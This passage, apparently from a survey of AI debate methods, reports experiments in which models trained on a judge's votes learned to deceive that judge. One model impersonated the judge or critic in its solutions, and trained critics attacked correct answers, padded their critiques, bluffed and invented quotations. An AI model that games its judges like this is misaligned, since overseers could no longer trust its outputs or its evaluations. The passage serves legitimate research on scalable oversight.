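Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. Training puts more pressure on a judge than a single debate does, because a system rewarded for every verdict in its favour will gradually discover whatever mistakes the judge makes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the ordinary setup, the model wrote a solution and its reward was the share of eight judge votes in its favour. In the debate setup, the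 same model also played a critic, whose reward was the remaining share.

Without the critic, the model soon learned to deceive the judge. It inserted text that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its solutions. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with the critic (74.7%) than without it (72.6%). Training with the true answers instead of a judge reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with a judge alone and training with the true answers.

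The critic gained from any objection that the judge believed, including false ones. The researchers told it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned from the reward to attack them anyway and to quibble over the wording of problems. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers prevented this with a limit of 150 words or fewer, though the limit could also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues now think that players trained by debate will exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. They also describe another 2026 experiment, by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

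An opponent's incentive to expose flaws is useful only to the extent that the judge can tell real flaws from invented ones. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words, the critic bluffed and invented quotations. Letting the first player reply to the critic restored most of the lost accuracy. Rebuttals made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because their critics had not been trained to win and so raised fewer false objections to rebut.

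### When the opponent is also the audience

In the persuasion dialogues described earlier, P had to convince C, so C was both opponent and judge. If C did not know about the reboot, P could win by leaving it out. When the operator is the judge instead, the operator does not need to know about the reboot, as long as C does and can point it out. But the operator has to choose between two agents that may both be misleading, whereas C only had to decide whether to accept P's claim.

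The parties also have different reasons to change their minds. When C is the audience and wants to know whether the disk is faulty, it gains by giving way to a good argument. In the game that Irving and colleagues designed, only the judge is supposed to learn, and a debater that gives way loses. In their example, a debate about where to go on holiday, Alice recommends Alaska, Bob proposes Bali, and Alice then switches to Hawaii. Bob should win even if Hawaii is the best choice, because his answer was enough to defeat her first one. Without a judge, a debate may settle nothing. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a model by Spector (2000) in which two parties disclose evidence to move each other's positions and end in a stable disagreement that no further evidence from either side can shift.

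Carro and colleagues observed both arrangements in one experiment. Panels of AI judges read a debate and then discussed the verdict, so each judge was both an opponent and an audience for the others. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Discussion did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63% before it and 62% after.
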